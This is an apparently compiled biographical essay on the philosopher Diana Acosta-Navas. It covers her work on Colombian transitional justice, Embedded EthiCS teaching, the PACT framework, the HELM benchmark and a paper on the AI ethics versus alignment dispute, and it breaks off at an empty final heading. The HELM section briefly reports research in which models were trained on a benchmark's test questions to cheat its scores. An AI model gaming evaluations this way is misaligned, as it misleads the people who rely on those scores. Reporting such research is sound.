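# The career and work of the philosopher Diana Acosta-Navas

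## Philosophical training in Colombia and at Harvard, and early work on justice after conflict

Diana Acosta-Navas is a Colombian-trained philosopher who works on business ethics, the ethics of artificial intelligence and the justice that states owe to victims of armed conflict. She is an assistant professor of management at Loyola University Chicago, specialising in business ethics. She came to Loyola from a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford University. Earlier, she was an adjunct lecturer in ethics and public policy at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government. In her first publications, she examined how a country should respond to mass violence. She later wrote about speech on digital platforms and who should shape AI.

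Three terms recur in that later work. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what its users post.

### From Bogotá to Harvard

Acosta-Navas earned a BA in philosophy at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá and an MA in philosophy at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, then went to Harvard for her doctorate. According to Loyola University Chicago's profile *Diana Acosta Navas*, she held a graduate fellowship at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics and a fellowship from the philosophy department in 2017–18, followed by a dissertation completion fellowship from the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences in 2020–21. In 2019 and 2020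 she worked in Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme that brings philosophers into computer science courses.

Acosta-Navas's Harvard dissertation, *Bounded Rights: Citizenship in Non-Ideal Settings*, dates from August 2021. *Placement*, the philosophy department's record of graduates' theses and jobs, lists the primary advisor by surname only, as Richard. Philosophers call circumstances "non-ideal" when people break the rules of justice or institutions lack the means to uphold them. *Bounded Rights* (Acosta-Navas 2021) asks when, if ever, a society may depart from the ordinary enforcement of human and civil rights to fix problems that stop some citizens from exercising those rights. Three independent papers take up versions of this question. The first concerns free speech online, where people are in separate informational silos. The second defends a view of truth commissions, and the third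 builds a framework for judging the institutions that deal with past atrocities.

The question is difficult because the departure from rights has to serve rights. A government that suspends ordinary prosecutions merely to keep the peace has a reason, but perhaps not one that a victim need accept. In *Diana Acosta Navas*, a biography from her Stanford years, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society writes that her early research examined how such institutions "can be morally justified to the victims of human rights violations". That is a stricter test than benefit to the country as a whole, since a settlement could save many lives and still not be justifiable to the victims.

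### Colombia's peace accord and the 2017 article

Transitional justice refers to the trials, truth commissions, reparations and reforms by which a society answers for mass violence after a conflict or dictatorship. Colombia is an unusually large case. Its internal armed conflict lasted about five decades, and Monroy-Santander's *Justice, truth and reparations* puts the number of victims at more than nine million.

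The Colombian government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a leftist guerrilla army, reached a peace agreement in August 2016 after four years of negotiation. Voters narrowly rejected it in a plebiscite on 2 October. The parties renegotiated the most controversial points and signed a new text in November. According to *Accountability in the Colombian Peace Agreement* (2017), much of the opposition had centred on the fifth chapter, which dealt with victims' rights and accountability for war crimes and serious human rights violations.

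According to the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), more than 60 victims of both sides travelled to Havana to testify before the negotiators and put proposals to them. The resulting agreement on victims created a truth commission, a body to find the disappeared, and a court for the crimes of the war, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace. Together these bodies were to serve the rights to truth, justice, reparation and a guarantee that the crimes would not recur.

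The system depended on a controversial bargain in which even people responsible for the most serious crimes could receive lighter punishment if they helped to satisfy victims' rights to truth, reparation and non-repetition. *A Balancing Act* (2019), a commentary published at Harvard Law School, reports the finding that this approach was much less punitive than international law seemed to require, although the Colombian side had felt bound to guarantee investigations and prosecutions.

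Acosta-Navas's first article on the subject, "The Search for Truth and the Dignity of Victims", appeared less than a year after the signing, in the Harvard Human Rights Journal's *Online Symposium on Transitional Justice* (2017). Its contributors, who wrote on Colombia, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Cambodia, considered whether a society may settle for more limited forms of accountability, for the sake of truth and reconciliation, when it is not "politically or practically feasible" to hold perpetrators criminally accountable. Other contributors on Colombia approached the question through the law of amnesties under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, or through the lessons of South Africa's truth commission. Acosta-Navas analysed the accord in terms of truth and the dignity of victims.

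In her dissertation, Acosta-Navas defends truth commissions as institutions that can restore victims' "human and civil dignity" through "the enablement of politically significant illocutions" (acts performed in speaking). This gives victims a larger role than serving as sources for a reliable record that might help prevent a repetition of the violence.

The term "illocution" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin and means the act that a speaker performs in saying something, such as promising, ordering or accusing. Performing the act takes more than the right words. "I sentence you to ten years", for example, sentences someone only if a judge says it in court. Accusation and testimony also depend on conditions, which mass violence tends to destroy. A displaced farmer may describe a massacre accurately for years without managing to testify, because officials treat the description as rumour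 or as a nuisance. A commission with public authority can supply the missing conditions, so that the same words count as testimony and the state owes the farmer an answer, and being owed an answer to one's complaints is a large part of being a citizen.

On this account, the hearing itself provides some justice, whatever happens to the final report. Colombia's truth commission did a good deal besides collecting information. In *Systematization of Acknowledgment Processes of the Commission for the Clarification of Truth*, ICTJ counts 68 processes in which the commission sought acknowledgement of victims, the harms they had suffered, and individual or collective responsibility for those harms. The count shows how seriously the commission took this task, but not whether the people who spoke gained stronger civic standing.

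### Retribution, holism and the 2021 chapter

Truth and dignity do not settle whether the reduced sentences are morally justified. Acosta-Navas (2021) took up that question in *Righting Wrongs or Wronging Rights?*, a chapter in the volume *Constitutionalism: Old Dilemmas, New Insights*. The chapter offers what its subtitle calls "an ethical perspective" on Colombia's integrated system and does not address whether such measures are legal. She uses conceptual analysis to set out two conceptions of justice that divide the field.

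The retributive conception, the more familiar one, usually holds that justice after a crime consists in punishing the wrongdoer as the crime deserves. On this view, every reduced sentence in Colombia is a loss of justice, though perhaps an excusable one that the country accepts in order to end the war. Holistic conceptions count truth, reparation, reform and reconciliation as parts of justice alongside punishment. A reduced sentence then need not be a loss overall, because truth or reparation may compensate victims for the shorter prison term.

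Acosta-Navas argues that neither view fully fits its standards to the conditions in which transitional institutions have to work, in particular wrongdoing on a vast scale and weak institutions. The retributive standard, for example, suits a society where serious crimes are exceptional and a functioning state can prosecute them one by one. When there are millions of victims and war has weakened the courts, full prosecution is impossible, so the standard condemns every available option equally and doesn't help in choosing among them.

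The charge is harder to make against holism, because holists usually present their view as the realistic one. But reparations, searches for the missing and institutional reform need competent and trusted public bodies just as trials do, and a weak state may deliver only a little of each. And if truth and repair can make up for missing punishment, a government may declare justice done while victims still have no court that would hear them if the violence came back.

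In the chapter, Acosta-Navas starts her own proposal from the victims' right to justice and tries to accommodate both sides. The proposal can keep the retributive idea that victims have a claim to proper redress, which a government may not simply redefine, and the holistic idea that a society emerging from war needs measures other than punishment. She connects these ideas by suggesting that transitional measures should aim to create the conditions that "enable and legitimize the future exercise of standardized procedures for redress". These procedures are the ordinary ones used by courts and complaints bodies, which treat like cases alike and are open to anyone with a grievance.

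Enabling ordinary procedures and legitimizing them are different tasks. Enabling them requires that the shooting stop, that evidence survive, and that judges be able to work in places armed groups used to control. Their legitimacy depends on whether people have reason to accept the results. In a country where state forces committed some of the atrocities, even a well-funded court could lack legitimacy, and public truth-telling might contribute something that money and personnel cannot.

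A retributivist would judge Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace by comparing its sentences with the crimes, while a holist would judge it as part of the whole package of measures. By Acosta-Navas's criterion, it should be judged by whether trading lighter punishment for confession leaves Colombia better able to give future victims an ordinary trial, or leads armed groups to expect special terms if they commit enough violence. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer could count against the accord.

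Other philosophers have also tried to move beyond this dispute. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Colleen Murphy distinguishes transitional justice from restorative justice, which centres on repairing relations after a wrong, and argues that transitions challenge traditional notions of justice everywhere. Acosta-Navas's proposal is more conservative in one respect, because it keeps ordinary redress as the goal and justifies exceptional institutions as a way of returning to it.

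### Does the proposal make today's victims wait?

An obvious objection to a criterion based on future procedures is that the people injured by the war have claims now, and some will die before the courts recover. If the benefit of a lenient settlement is a justice system that works for the next generation, today's victims bear the burden of that leniency while others benefit.

Critics of the accord made a version of this argument while the talks were still going on. *Peace with Justice or Peace versus Justice in Colombia*, Stanford Law School's notice for a debate on the deal, reports the view of José Miguel Vivanco, then Americas director at Human Rights Watch. He said that the justice component, under which FARC and military leaders responsible for atrocities could avoid prison by confessing, "sacrifices the right to justice" of the victims.

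A natural reply is that if the state could not have prosecuted these crimes, the accord took nothing from the victims by declining to. This reply is strong for the mass of cases but much weaker for the leaders, who are the people Vivanco had in mind. The 2017 symposium question referred to what is not *politically or practically* feasible, and these are different limits. Millions of individual trials would be impossible in practice. The obstacle to trying a few dozen commanders was political, because they were negotiating the agreement and would hardly have signed one that imprisoned them for a long time.

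It also doesn't help much to say that justice is only delayed. A commander who has confessed and served a lighter sentence will not ordinarily be tried again for the same crime once the courts are stronger, so that commander's victims will ordinarily get no other procedure. The objection therefore succeeds if the proposal is meant as a full account of what the state owes, but it is weaker if the proposal is a way of choosing among feasible institutions, with a minimum that each living victim can claim immediately.

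The best candidate for that minimum is in Acosta-Navas's other work. If a truth commission restores victims' standing to accuse and to demand an answer, the victims themselves receive something in the present. This does not replace a conviction, but it means the settlement treats them as people with claims while the ordinary courts are still recovering, which is closer to what justification *to the victims* would require.

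### Jineth Bedoya Lima and the standing of a witness

Acosta-Navas used the case of Jineth Bedoya Lima, a Colombian journalist, to make the argument in public. On 25 May 2000 Bedoya Lima went to a prison in Bogotá to interview a member of a paramilitary group. She was investigating the deaths of 26 inmates and alleged arms trafficking inside the prison. Men abducted her outside it, then beat, raped and tortured her. She spent part of the next two decades investigating the crime herself. On 18 October 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found Colombia responsible for violating her rights, including those to personal liberty and freedom of expression, and for failing to investigate the threats she received before and after the attack.

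The court ordered both punishment and recognition, without offering one in exchange for the other. Colombia had to investigate, prosecute and punish those responsible, and fund programmes that protect women journalists. It also had to create a centre to commemorate women victims of sexual violence in the conflict and recognise women's investigative journalism. The centre was to be named No Es Hora De Callar ("it is not time to be silent"), after Bedoya Lima's long-running campaign.

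Boston University marked the ruling with a public event and a workshop with the journalist Bedoya Lima. Acosta-Navas, by then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spoke at the event and joined the scholars advising on the centre's vision. According to *Restoring Dignity to Victims of Sexual Violence in Colombia*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, she said that state-sponsored institutions can enable victims to testify and so help "restore their standing as full members of a political community". She argued that these institutions recognise victims as bearers of rights, which makes the state and the community answerable to them. She also said that Bedoya Lima's words had created "an arch of responsibility between the victims and the rest of society".

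That last remark raises a difficulty for the theory. Bedoya Lima had campaigned for more than a decade before the state offered any platform. If her words had already built the arch, it is not obvious what an official centre adds. Acosta-Navas answered that the state would now take part in recognising both the suffering of victims and its own failure to address it. Only the state can admit that failure, even if a campaigner has already proved it.

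Official platforms also have a drawback, because officials decide what they will hear. *Truth and Sensibility* (2020), a study of victims' narratives in Colombia, follows a man named José Luis who sought legal recognition as a victim under the country's reparations law. The first step was a *declaración*, a statement to a government representative, in which he blamed guerrillas for his displacement and left out his drug use. He had told the researcher a different story. The *declaración* is an application for benefits, and a truth commission or a memorial centre may well leave more room for an untidy account. Still, if testimony restores standing because an institution accepts it, people will learn what the institution accepts and may alter their stories to fit, as José Luis did for the official record.

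## Teaching ethics inside computer science at Harvard and Stanford

Acosta-Navas began teaching computer scientists while writing her dissertation on when a society may depart from ordinary rights. In spring 2019 she taught sessions in three Harvard courses through Embedded EthiCS, and by the following year one of those courses included a version of her dissertation's question.

### A philosopher in the computer science classroom

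The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS in 2017. A philosopher, usually a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow, works with a course's instructor to pick an ethical question that the technical material raises, then builds and teaches a module on it, typically a single lecture in a semester-long course. The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* describes a module in which students of systems security debated whether a company may booby-trap its own data to destroy an intruder's computer. The philosophers refine the modules together in a weekly seminar and publish them for other teachers. A list that Explore AI Ethics retrieved in March 2020 has 15 modules, three of them by Acosta-Navas.

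One of the programme's founders argued that separate ethics courses "send the message that ethics is something that you think about after" the real computer science, Wang reports in *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, a column in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. Money was also a factor. Simmons told Lattman, in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, that the programme could not mount a full set of team-taught seminars, so it chose a format that could spread across the curriculum. The two reasons conflict a little, since one lecture a semester is cheap but can also look like an afterthought.

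Some students saw it that way. Lattman, a Crimson writer who was taking a programming course, went to its ethics session with about 50 of the nearly 200 students enrolled. The lecturer spent 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible" and then turned to cases, such as a hiring algorithm that discriminated by sex. Lattman left able to say who was responsible, but with no idea whether an engineer whose manager orders a harmful algorithm should refuse, picket or quit. Another student complained that the right answer was usually obvious in advance. Wang heard from students who skipped ungraded ethics assignments. Wang also objected that the programme serves only computer scientists, arguing that future policymakers need to understand the technology too.

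Simmons replied that feedback had been "extremely positive" and that repeated modules should have an effect, which will show only in graduates' later work. Matthew Kopec, the programme's director, largely conceded Wang's point, saying that computer science professors don't have time to integrate the ethics more closely and that dedicated faculty posts would solve many of the problems. Simmons's reply is reasonable, but it leaves the programme without a test for now, because positive feedback on a session is weak evidence that students will act differently at work. Faculty have become more receptive, though, and Kopec told the Harvard Gazette that they now request more modules than the programme can run.

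### Privacy as a right or an interest

Two of Acosta-Navas's modules dealt with electronic privacy, one for beginners and one for graduate students. She built both on cases that get harder as the session goes on.

*CS 001- Great Ideas in Computer Science* (2023), Acosta-Navas's published plan for the introductory course, begins with the case of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data to influence an election. Nearly everyone agrees that something went wrong there, so students have to identify exactly how the consultancy wronged the users. In the second case, Facebook analyses users' posts without their consent to identify people at risk of suicide. Here the use of data benefits the people whose privacy it invades. In the third, users have agreed to let a company do whatever it likes with their data, and students consider whether that agreement makes every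 use permissible.

The suicide case introduces a distinction between rights and interests. If privacy is an interest, the chance of saving a life will often outweigh it, but if it is a right, a benefit to the user is not enough by itself to override it. In the graduate course on big data systems, students first voted anonymously on whether the programme was permissible, then used the distinction to explain their votes.

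Acosta-Navas changed that course's third case from one year to the next. The 2019 version, set out in *CS265- Big Data Systems* (Acosta-Navas, 2023), used facial recognition software that predicts sexual orientation. The discussion covered two problems with consent. One is the "transparency paradox", in which a privacy notice short enough to read leaves out what matters, while a complete one is too long for anybody to read. The other is the "tyranny of the minority", in which information disclosed by a few people reveals things about the many who don't disclose it. If some people post photographs and state their orientation, a model can learn from them to guess the orientation of everyone else, so refusing consent no longer protects people.

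In spring 2020 she replaced this case with smartphone contact tracing, and students read a paper on an app from the MIT Media Lab. *CS 265* (2023), her plan for the 2020 session, includes the question whether there are "extenuating circumstances in which our privacy rights are overridden". Her dissertation addressed a similar problem in the context of a civil war. The students liked the case, but the session had moved to Zoom and ran slowly, so she had to cut the final discussion short. She advised later instructors to drop 10 to 15 per cent of their material when teaching online.

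### How a list of numbers can hold a stereotype

The third module, for a graduate course on natural language processing, was more technical. A word embedding represents a word's meaning as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from text. Mathigon's *Bias in Word Embeddings* explains that many embeddings rely on counts of which words appear together, so words with similar meanings get similar numbers.

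A toy example with two numbers per word shows what can go wrong. (Real embeddings use far more, and the numbers carry no labels.) Suppose the first number tracks gender and the second tracks how closely a word is tied to an occupation:

| Word | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 |
| woman | −1 | 1 |
| programmer | 0.8 | 3 |
| homemaker | −0.9 | 3 |

"Programmer" gets 0.8 because it often appeared near words about men in the training text, though nothing in its meaning is male. To complete the analogy "man is to programmer as woman is to ...", the software adds the step from "man" to "woman", (−2, 0), to "programmer". The result is (−1.2, 3), and the nearest word is "homemaker". "Programmer" is also closer to "man" (2.0 units) than to "woman" (2.7 units). A recruiting tool that used these distances to match applicants to jobs could rank men higher even if no one had written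 a rule about sex.

Acosta-Navas assigned a 2016 paper in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found such analogies in an embedding trained on Google News articles. They also proposed a repair. In the toy example, it means setting the gender number for "programmer" to zero, which places the word 2.2 units from both "man" and "woman".

But correcting an embedding should not remove gender from every word, since "queen" ought to keep it. In *CS 287* (2023), Acosta-Navas's plan for the module, students mark which analogies in a list reflect stereotypes. Homemaker/computer scientist clearly does, queen/king clearly does not, and diva/rockstar and interior designer/architect are debatable. The debatable pairs show why the problem is partly philosophical. The arithmetic does not determine which associations belong to a word's meaning and which are prejudice, so whoever corrects an embedding has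 to decide.

The session also covered the difference between representational harm, which reinforces a stereotype about a group, and allocative harm, which deprives people of something such as a job. It ended with the idea that technical fixes need to accompany wider cultural change, because people often don't notice their own biases. For homework, students compared two programs for captioning photographs. One guesses a person's gender from the setting, while the other relies on the person's appearance and gives both genders equal probability when that evidence is hidden. Students had to say whether either program could entrench stereotypes and whom it might harm.

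In a survey afterwards, 85.1 per cent of students said they found the module interesting and 77.7 per cent said it had helped them think more clearly about the ethical issues. Acosta-Navas was more critical, writing that the opening should be more engaging, the philosophical questions should be more specific from early on, and a computer scientist should ideally present the technical part. In Lattman's article, one student made a related complaint that many of the philosophers had a noticeable gap in their technical knowledge.

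### The Stanford fellowship

Stanford set up an Embedded EthiCS program in 2020, with help from Harvard. The political scientist Rob Reich told Stanford News (2020) that the aim was to make questions of ethics and policy "inescapable" for technology majors. After her Harvard doctorate, Acosta-Navas became an Embedded Ethics Fellow at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. According to the center's biography, the fellowship was part of a partnership that included the Institute for Human-Centered AI and the computer science department. She held the post by the time of the Bedoya Lima event, which followed the court's ruling of October 2021, and was still at the center in the 2022–23 academic year.

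The work of Kathleen Creel, the first fellow, best shows what the job involved. According to Stanford Engineering's *A new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*, Creel worked with the instructors of nine courses to include ethics throughout their lectures, discussions and assignments, sometimes for only a minute or five at a time. In an algorithms course, students chose warehouse sites for a distributor to keep costs down. Their solutions turned out to leave Black neighbourhoods that lenders had historically shut out without one-day delivery. The students then had to write a second algorithm that balanced cost against even coverage.

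This partly answers Lattman's complaint, because students have to build the alternative as well as recognise the harm. It does not help an engineer whose manager prefers the cheaper version. Creel said students also wanted help building the "moral courage" to say no when they had little power, which is much harder to teach through a problem set.

Acosta-Navas also did research during the fellowship. *Past Collaborative Research & Projects*, the McCoy Family Center's list, records two projects involving her under 2022–23, both supported by Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub. She led "Beyond Moderation", which aimed to bring experts together to discuss whether content moderation could help ease violent conflict. This was an early step in her research on online speech. She also collaborated on a project led by Hari Subramonyam, which planned workshops where engineers, users, lawyers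 and ethicists would develop guidelines for choosing the data used to train machine learning systems.

### "Envisioning Communities" and the meaning of social good

Acosta-Navas also wrote two papers with computer scientists. The first came out of Harvard and dealt with "AI for social good", a label that researchers and companies attach to work in fields from healthcare to wildlife conservation. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that the label lacks a standard. Acosta-Navas was the only philosopher among the four authors.

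They first reject the standard that comes most easily to engineers, maximising total benefit. They compare it to a known fault in machine learning. If 95 of 100 training examples belong to one class, a program that always guesses that class is 95 per cent accurate but wrong about the other five. A policy that maximises total welfare can fail minorities in the same way. They argue that asking only that a project improve on the status quo is no better, because that test also ignores who gains, which rights are overridden, and the fact that people's preferences depend on their circumstances, since someone with few options may have learned to want little.

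They judge a policy by what it enables people to do and be, rather than by total welfare, using the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability depends on a person's own traits, the resources available and the surrounding society. Predictive policing shows why all three matter. Extra patrols may give residents more freedom by protecting them from armed robbery, but if the patrols also worsen unequal treatment by the police, some residents lose freedom even as the crime figures improve.

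The framework is called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). Researchers first identify everyone the project would affect, including marginalised groups, and agree with them on which capabilities to pursue before choosing any technology. Participants receive compensation and can end the project. The community judges the results both during and after the work. The people affected do more than supply information, as do the victims in Acosta-Navas's account of truth commissions.

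PACT relies on moderated deliberation rather than voting alone because a majority might, for example, vote to build a factory beside a river while the people living at the site would bear the pollution. The deliberation seeks decisions that everyone can reasonably accept and gives special weight to the most vulnerable. The paper's example is a pair of workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, which some of its authors helped to run. Health officials, non-profits, industry experts and researchers identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. This is rather thin evidence for PACT, because the participants listed are professionals, and the framework's first question is how the affected community itself takes part.

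There is also a tension in the theory, because Bondi and colleagues want communities to define social good but rule out in advance any decision that strips individuals of basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare. It would be odd to object to that limit, but it means the community does not have the final say. And if hardship shapes what people want, it will also shape what they ask for in a workshop. Deliberation may help them imagine more, though Bondi and colleagues do not show that it does. They also endorse no particular method for measuring capabilities.

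They acknowledge that an ordinary experimental section may take a week to prepare, while a field deployment can take months or years and earns little extra credit from reviewers. This hurts doctoral students and untenured faculty most, so the paper recommends that universities and conferences change what they reward.

### Holistic Evaluation of Language Models

The second collaboration had 50 authors and a largely technical aim. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark for comparing language models under the same conditions. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2023.

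Developers had been choosing their own tests. On average, a model had results for only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the figure to 96 per cent. It covered 30 models from 12 organisations and 42 scenarios, meaning uses such as answering questions or summarising news. For the 16 core scenarios the team measured seven things wherever it could:

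- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness to changes such as typing errors
- fairness, for example across dialects
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The other 26 scenarios examined particular skills and risks, including reasoning, copyright and disinformation.

The main result concerned instruction-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had received it, came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. An Anthropic model with similar training ranked in the top three on all of them, despite being less than a tenth the size of a rival from Microsoft and NVIDIA. This suggested that performance did not depend on size alone, though two models from two companies are a small sample. Measuring more than accuracy was also useful, because it showed that the Microsoft and NVIDIA model's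 score on one reading test fell from 72.6 to 38.9 per cent when the team made small changes to the text.

On a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards society's prejudices, a finding that recalls the word-embedding module.

According to the paper, Acosta-Navas "contributed to the design and analysis of the disinformation scenarios and metrics", while Benjamin Newman led that work, including the evaluation by human judges. The team tested whether models could write headlines supporting a given claim and messages urging people to take certain actions. The largest models were effective at the headlines, but results for the messages were mixed. Her part was therefore specific and fairly small, and the findings on instruction-tuning and accuracy were the wider team's work.

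The scores were also less reliable than a ranking suggests. One model scored 79.1 per cent on a multiple-choice test when given each answer separately, but 30.2 per cent when given them together. The authors also warned that they knew little about whether models had been trained on the test questions. Public tests make it easy to do this on purpose. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated this with "cheating" models trained on the test questions of HELM-lite, a ten-scenario version of HELM.

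HELM grew for several years after the paper. Its project page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists offshoots for images, audio and medicine, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models added *HELM Arabic* in December 2025. The benchmark entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under the center's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards available but add no new features or evaluations, and some tests may stop working as the outside services they depend on change.

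## The move to Loyola and writing on who should shape AI

Acosta-Navas joined the Quinlan School of Business at Loyola University Chicago as an assistant professor, most likely in fall 2023. The school's *Meet the new faculty* page gives fall 2024 in its text but 2023 in its photo caption. The caption is probably right, because the page was already online in May 2024 and her Stanford fellowship ran into the 2022–23 academic year.

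The school described two lines of research, one on free speech and digital platforms and the other on what businesses owe to peacebuilding after a conflict. The second extends her Colombian work from the duties of the state to those of companies.

According to Loyola University Chicago, she teaches Ethics in Business and is AI Ethics Director of the school's Lab for Applied AI. In 2023 Google made a gift to support her research. Google develops foundation models and owns YouTube, so it has a stake in much of what she writes about, although her later chapter on philanthropy criticises companies in that position. In 2025 Loyola awarded her a summer grant for a project on the ethics of AI agents and "AI-driven augmentation". Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and augmentation generally means using AI to extend what people can do rather than to replace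 them. Loyola's list of her publications includes nothing from the project.

### The dispute over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit AI's damage to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

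Bristow and Thorburn (2023) responded that December with *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*. Acosta-Navas joined as third author for the revised version of September 2024, so the account of the quarrel largely predates her involvement. The revision adds a passage of political philosophy, a longer case for cooperation and a reference to *Envisioning Communities*. Judging only by the timing, these look like her contributions. In October 2024, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) published a one-page summary, *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

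The paper begins with the labels, because nearly all of them insult somebody. "Near-term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for a long time. "Safety", when it refers only to extinction, implies that a biased algorithm is no threat to the people it harms. "Ethics" is odd as a name for one side when some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are on the other. The authors settle for capitalized Ethics and Alignment, as names for two stereotypes that they think are far too simple:

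| | Ethics | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage | Human extinction |
| Source of the danger | Human prejudice, which technology reflects and amplifies | The difficulty of specifying human aims in code |
| Kind of problem | Social | Technical |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Human control over AI's course | High, so builders are fully accountable | Limited by economic and strategic pressures |
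| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Takes its motivation from them |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Longtermism is, roughly, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today.

People on the Ethics side complain of being treated with contempt. Some spent years warning about harmful algorithms without getting much attention or money, and some lost their jobs for it, often at companies that now invest heavily in Alignment. They think Alignment is better organised and better at placing sympathisers in influential positions, and that it distracts regulators from present harms. They also find its science sloppy, since people who warn of extinction often don't explain how AI would cause it. They suspect that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to affect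 them.

People on the Alignment side feel that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. If the danger is real, working only on bias may be futile. They also resent critics for calling their concern a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and for dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect". They particularly object to TESCREAL, an acronym that critics coined to group seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. Some critics go further and trace all of Alignment's concerns to racism or eugenics.

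### A disagreement about probability

Bristow and Thorburn trace most of these complaints to one disagreement. Alignment researchers generally think that if technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible for the foreseeable future, if it exists at all.

Suppose two people have the same values and care equally about everyone AI might harm, but one puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in ten and the other at one in a million. They will disagree about how urgent the problem is, how to divide a research budget and how strict the law should be. They may also start to doubt each other's good faith, because the first thinks it reckless to ignore the danger and the second suspects that spending money on it is a pretext.

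The two communities also have different manners. Ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, while many members of Alignment come from effective altruism and the "rationality" community. Bristow and Thorburn had heard of Alignment people going to Ethics conferences and asking researchers directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue agents. The researchers felt interrogated, though the visitors may have thought the question was normal.

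The two groups agree on much. Both want responsible development, think technology companies usually fail to take it seriously, and support many of the same regulations. Both also worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, which can lead a company to release a biased product as easily as a dangerous one.

### Where the two-camp picture breaks down

Most people fit neither stereotype. The 2024 version lists, among others, effective accelerationists (who want AI development to go faster), open-source developers, security professionals and the "majority world" outside the rich countries. People also combine views in unexpected ways. Someone may expect AI to take over most economically useful tasks soon and still find talk of extinction absurd. People on both the political left and right take the possibility of uncontrollable AI seriously.

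Companies can also benefit commercially from talk of extinction. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It also allows them to call for regulation of future systems while avoiding rules for the ones they already sell, and burdensome rules can keep smaller competitors out. Academics who warn about extinction may therefore serve corporate interests without meaning to. Bristow and colleagues add that this holds whether or not the warning is true.

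The most philosophical passage, new in 2024, deals with good ideas that are mixed with bad ones. It borrows a distinction from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. A *concept* is a general idea that nearly everyone can accept, such as justice. A *conception* is a particular interpretation of it, such as the view that justice means giving people what they deserve. Bristow and colleagues argue that the TESCREAL criticism is aimed at one conception of AI safety, which includes a view about the place of human-level AI in history and whether it is desirable. A person can reject that conception, keep the concept and try to develop a better conception.

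This is a good reply to guilt by association, since an idea with objectionable origins can still be sound. It works less well against critics who object to the concept itself. The authors describe the concept as AI safety "or responsible AI more broadly". Hardly anyone opposes responsible AI, but people can support it without thinking that research on runaway systems deserves money. If the concept is AI safety in the narrower sense, many on the Ethics side may say they never accepted it.

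The paper does not judge the underlying ethical questions. It leaves the question of how much "corrupt" ideologies influence Alignment to future research and takes no position on how likely AI is to escape control. That restraint suits a mediator, but someone who believes that the ideology influences the whole Alignment agenda will want the question of influence answered before agreeing to work with its supporters.

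### Five ways to cooperate

The argument for cooperation draws on research into political conflict. When opinions sort into two exclusive groups, stereotypes become easier to apply and people with mixed views lose their voice. The authors cite climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as cases where division weakened the collective response. They propose five remedies:

- Governments and other institutions can give separate teams responsibility for separate concerns.
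- People from different backgrounds can work on joint projects, such as an open letter that asked for a "safe harbor" for independent evaluation of AI.
- Researchers can test disputed claims, for instance whether current systems make bioterrorism easier, or whether Ethics and Alignment really compete for money and attention.
- Individuals can act as "surprising validators", who speak up when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.
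- Organisations can give the public a part in decisions about AI, as OpenAI's grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI tried to do.

Testing fits the diagnosis best, because disputes about probability are factual. But the central question is how systems far more capable than today's will behave, and experiments on existing systems can only reduce the uncertainty. The paper's conclusion complicates the diagnosis by suggesting that the whole disagreement can be seen as value pluralism, meaning that people rank several real goods differently. That describes a dispute over whether present or future people should come first, but it fits the one-in-ten example poorly, since the people in it rank everything the same way.

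In 2023 Bristow and Thorburn wrote that schemes for public involvement deserved scrutiny, "especially when funded by industry". The 2024 list omits this useful warning, although OpenAI and Meta were behind two of its examples.

### Are there two sides to reconcile?

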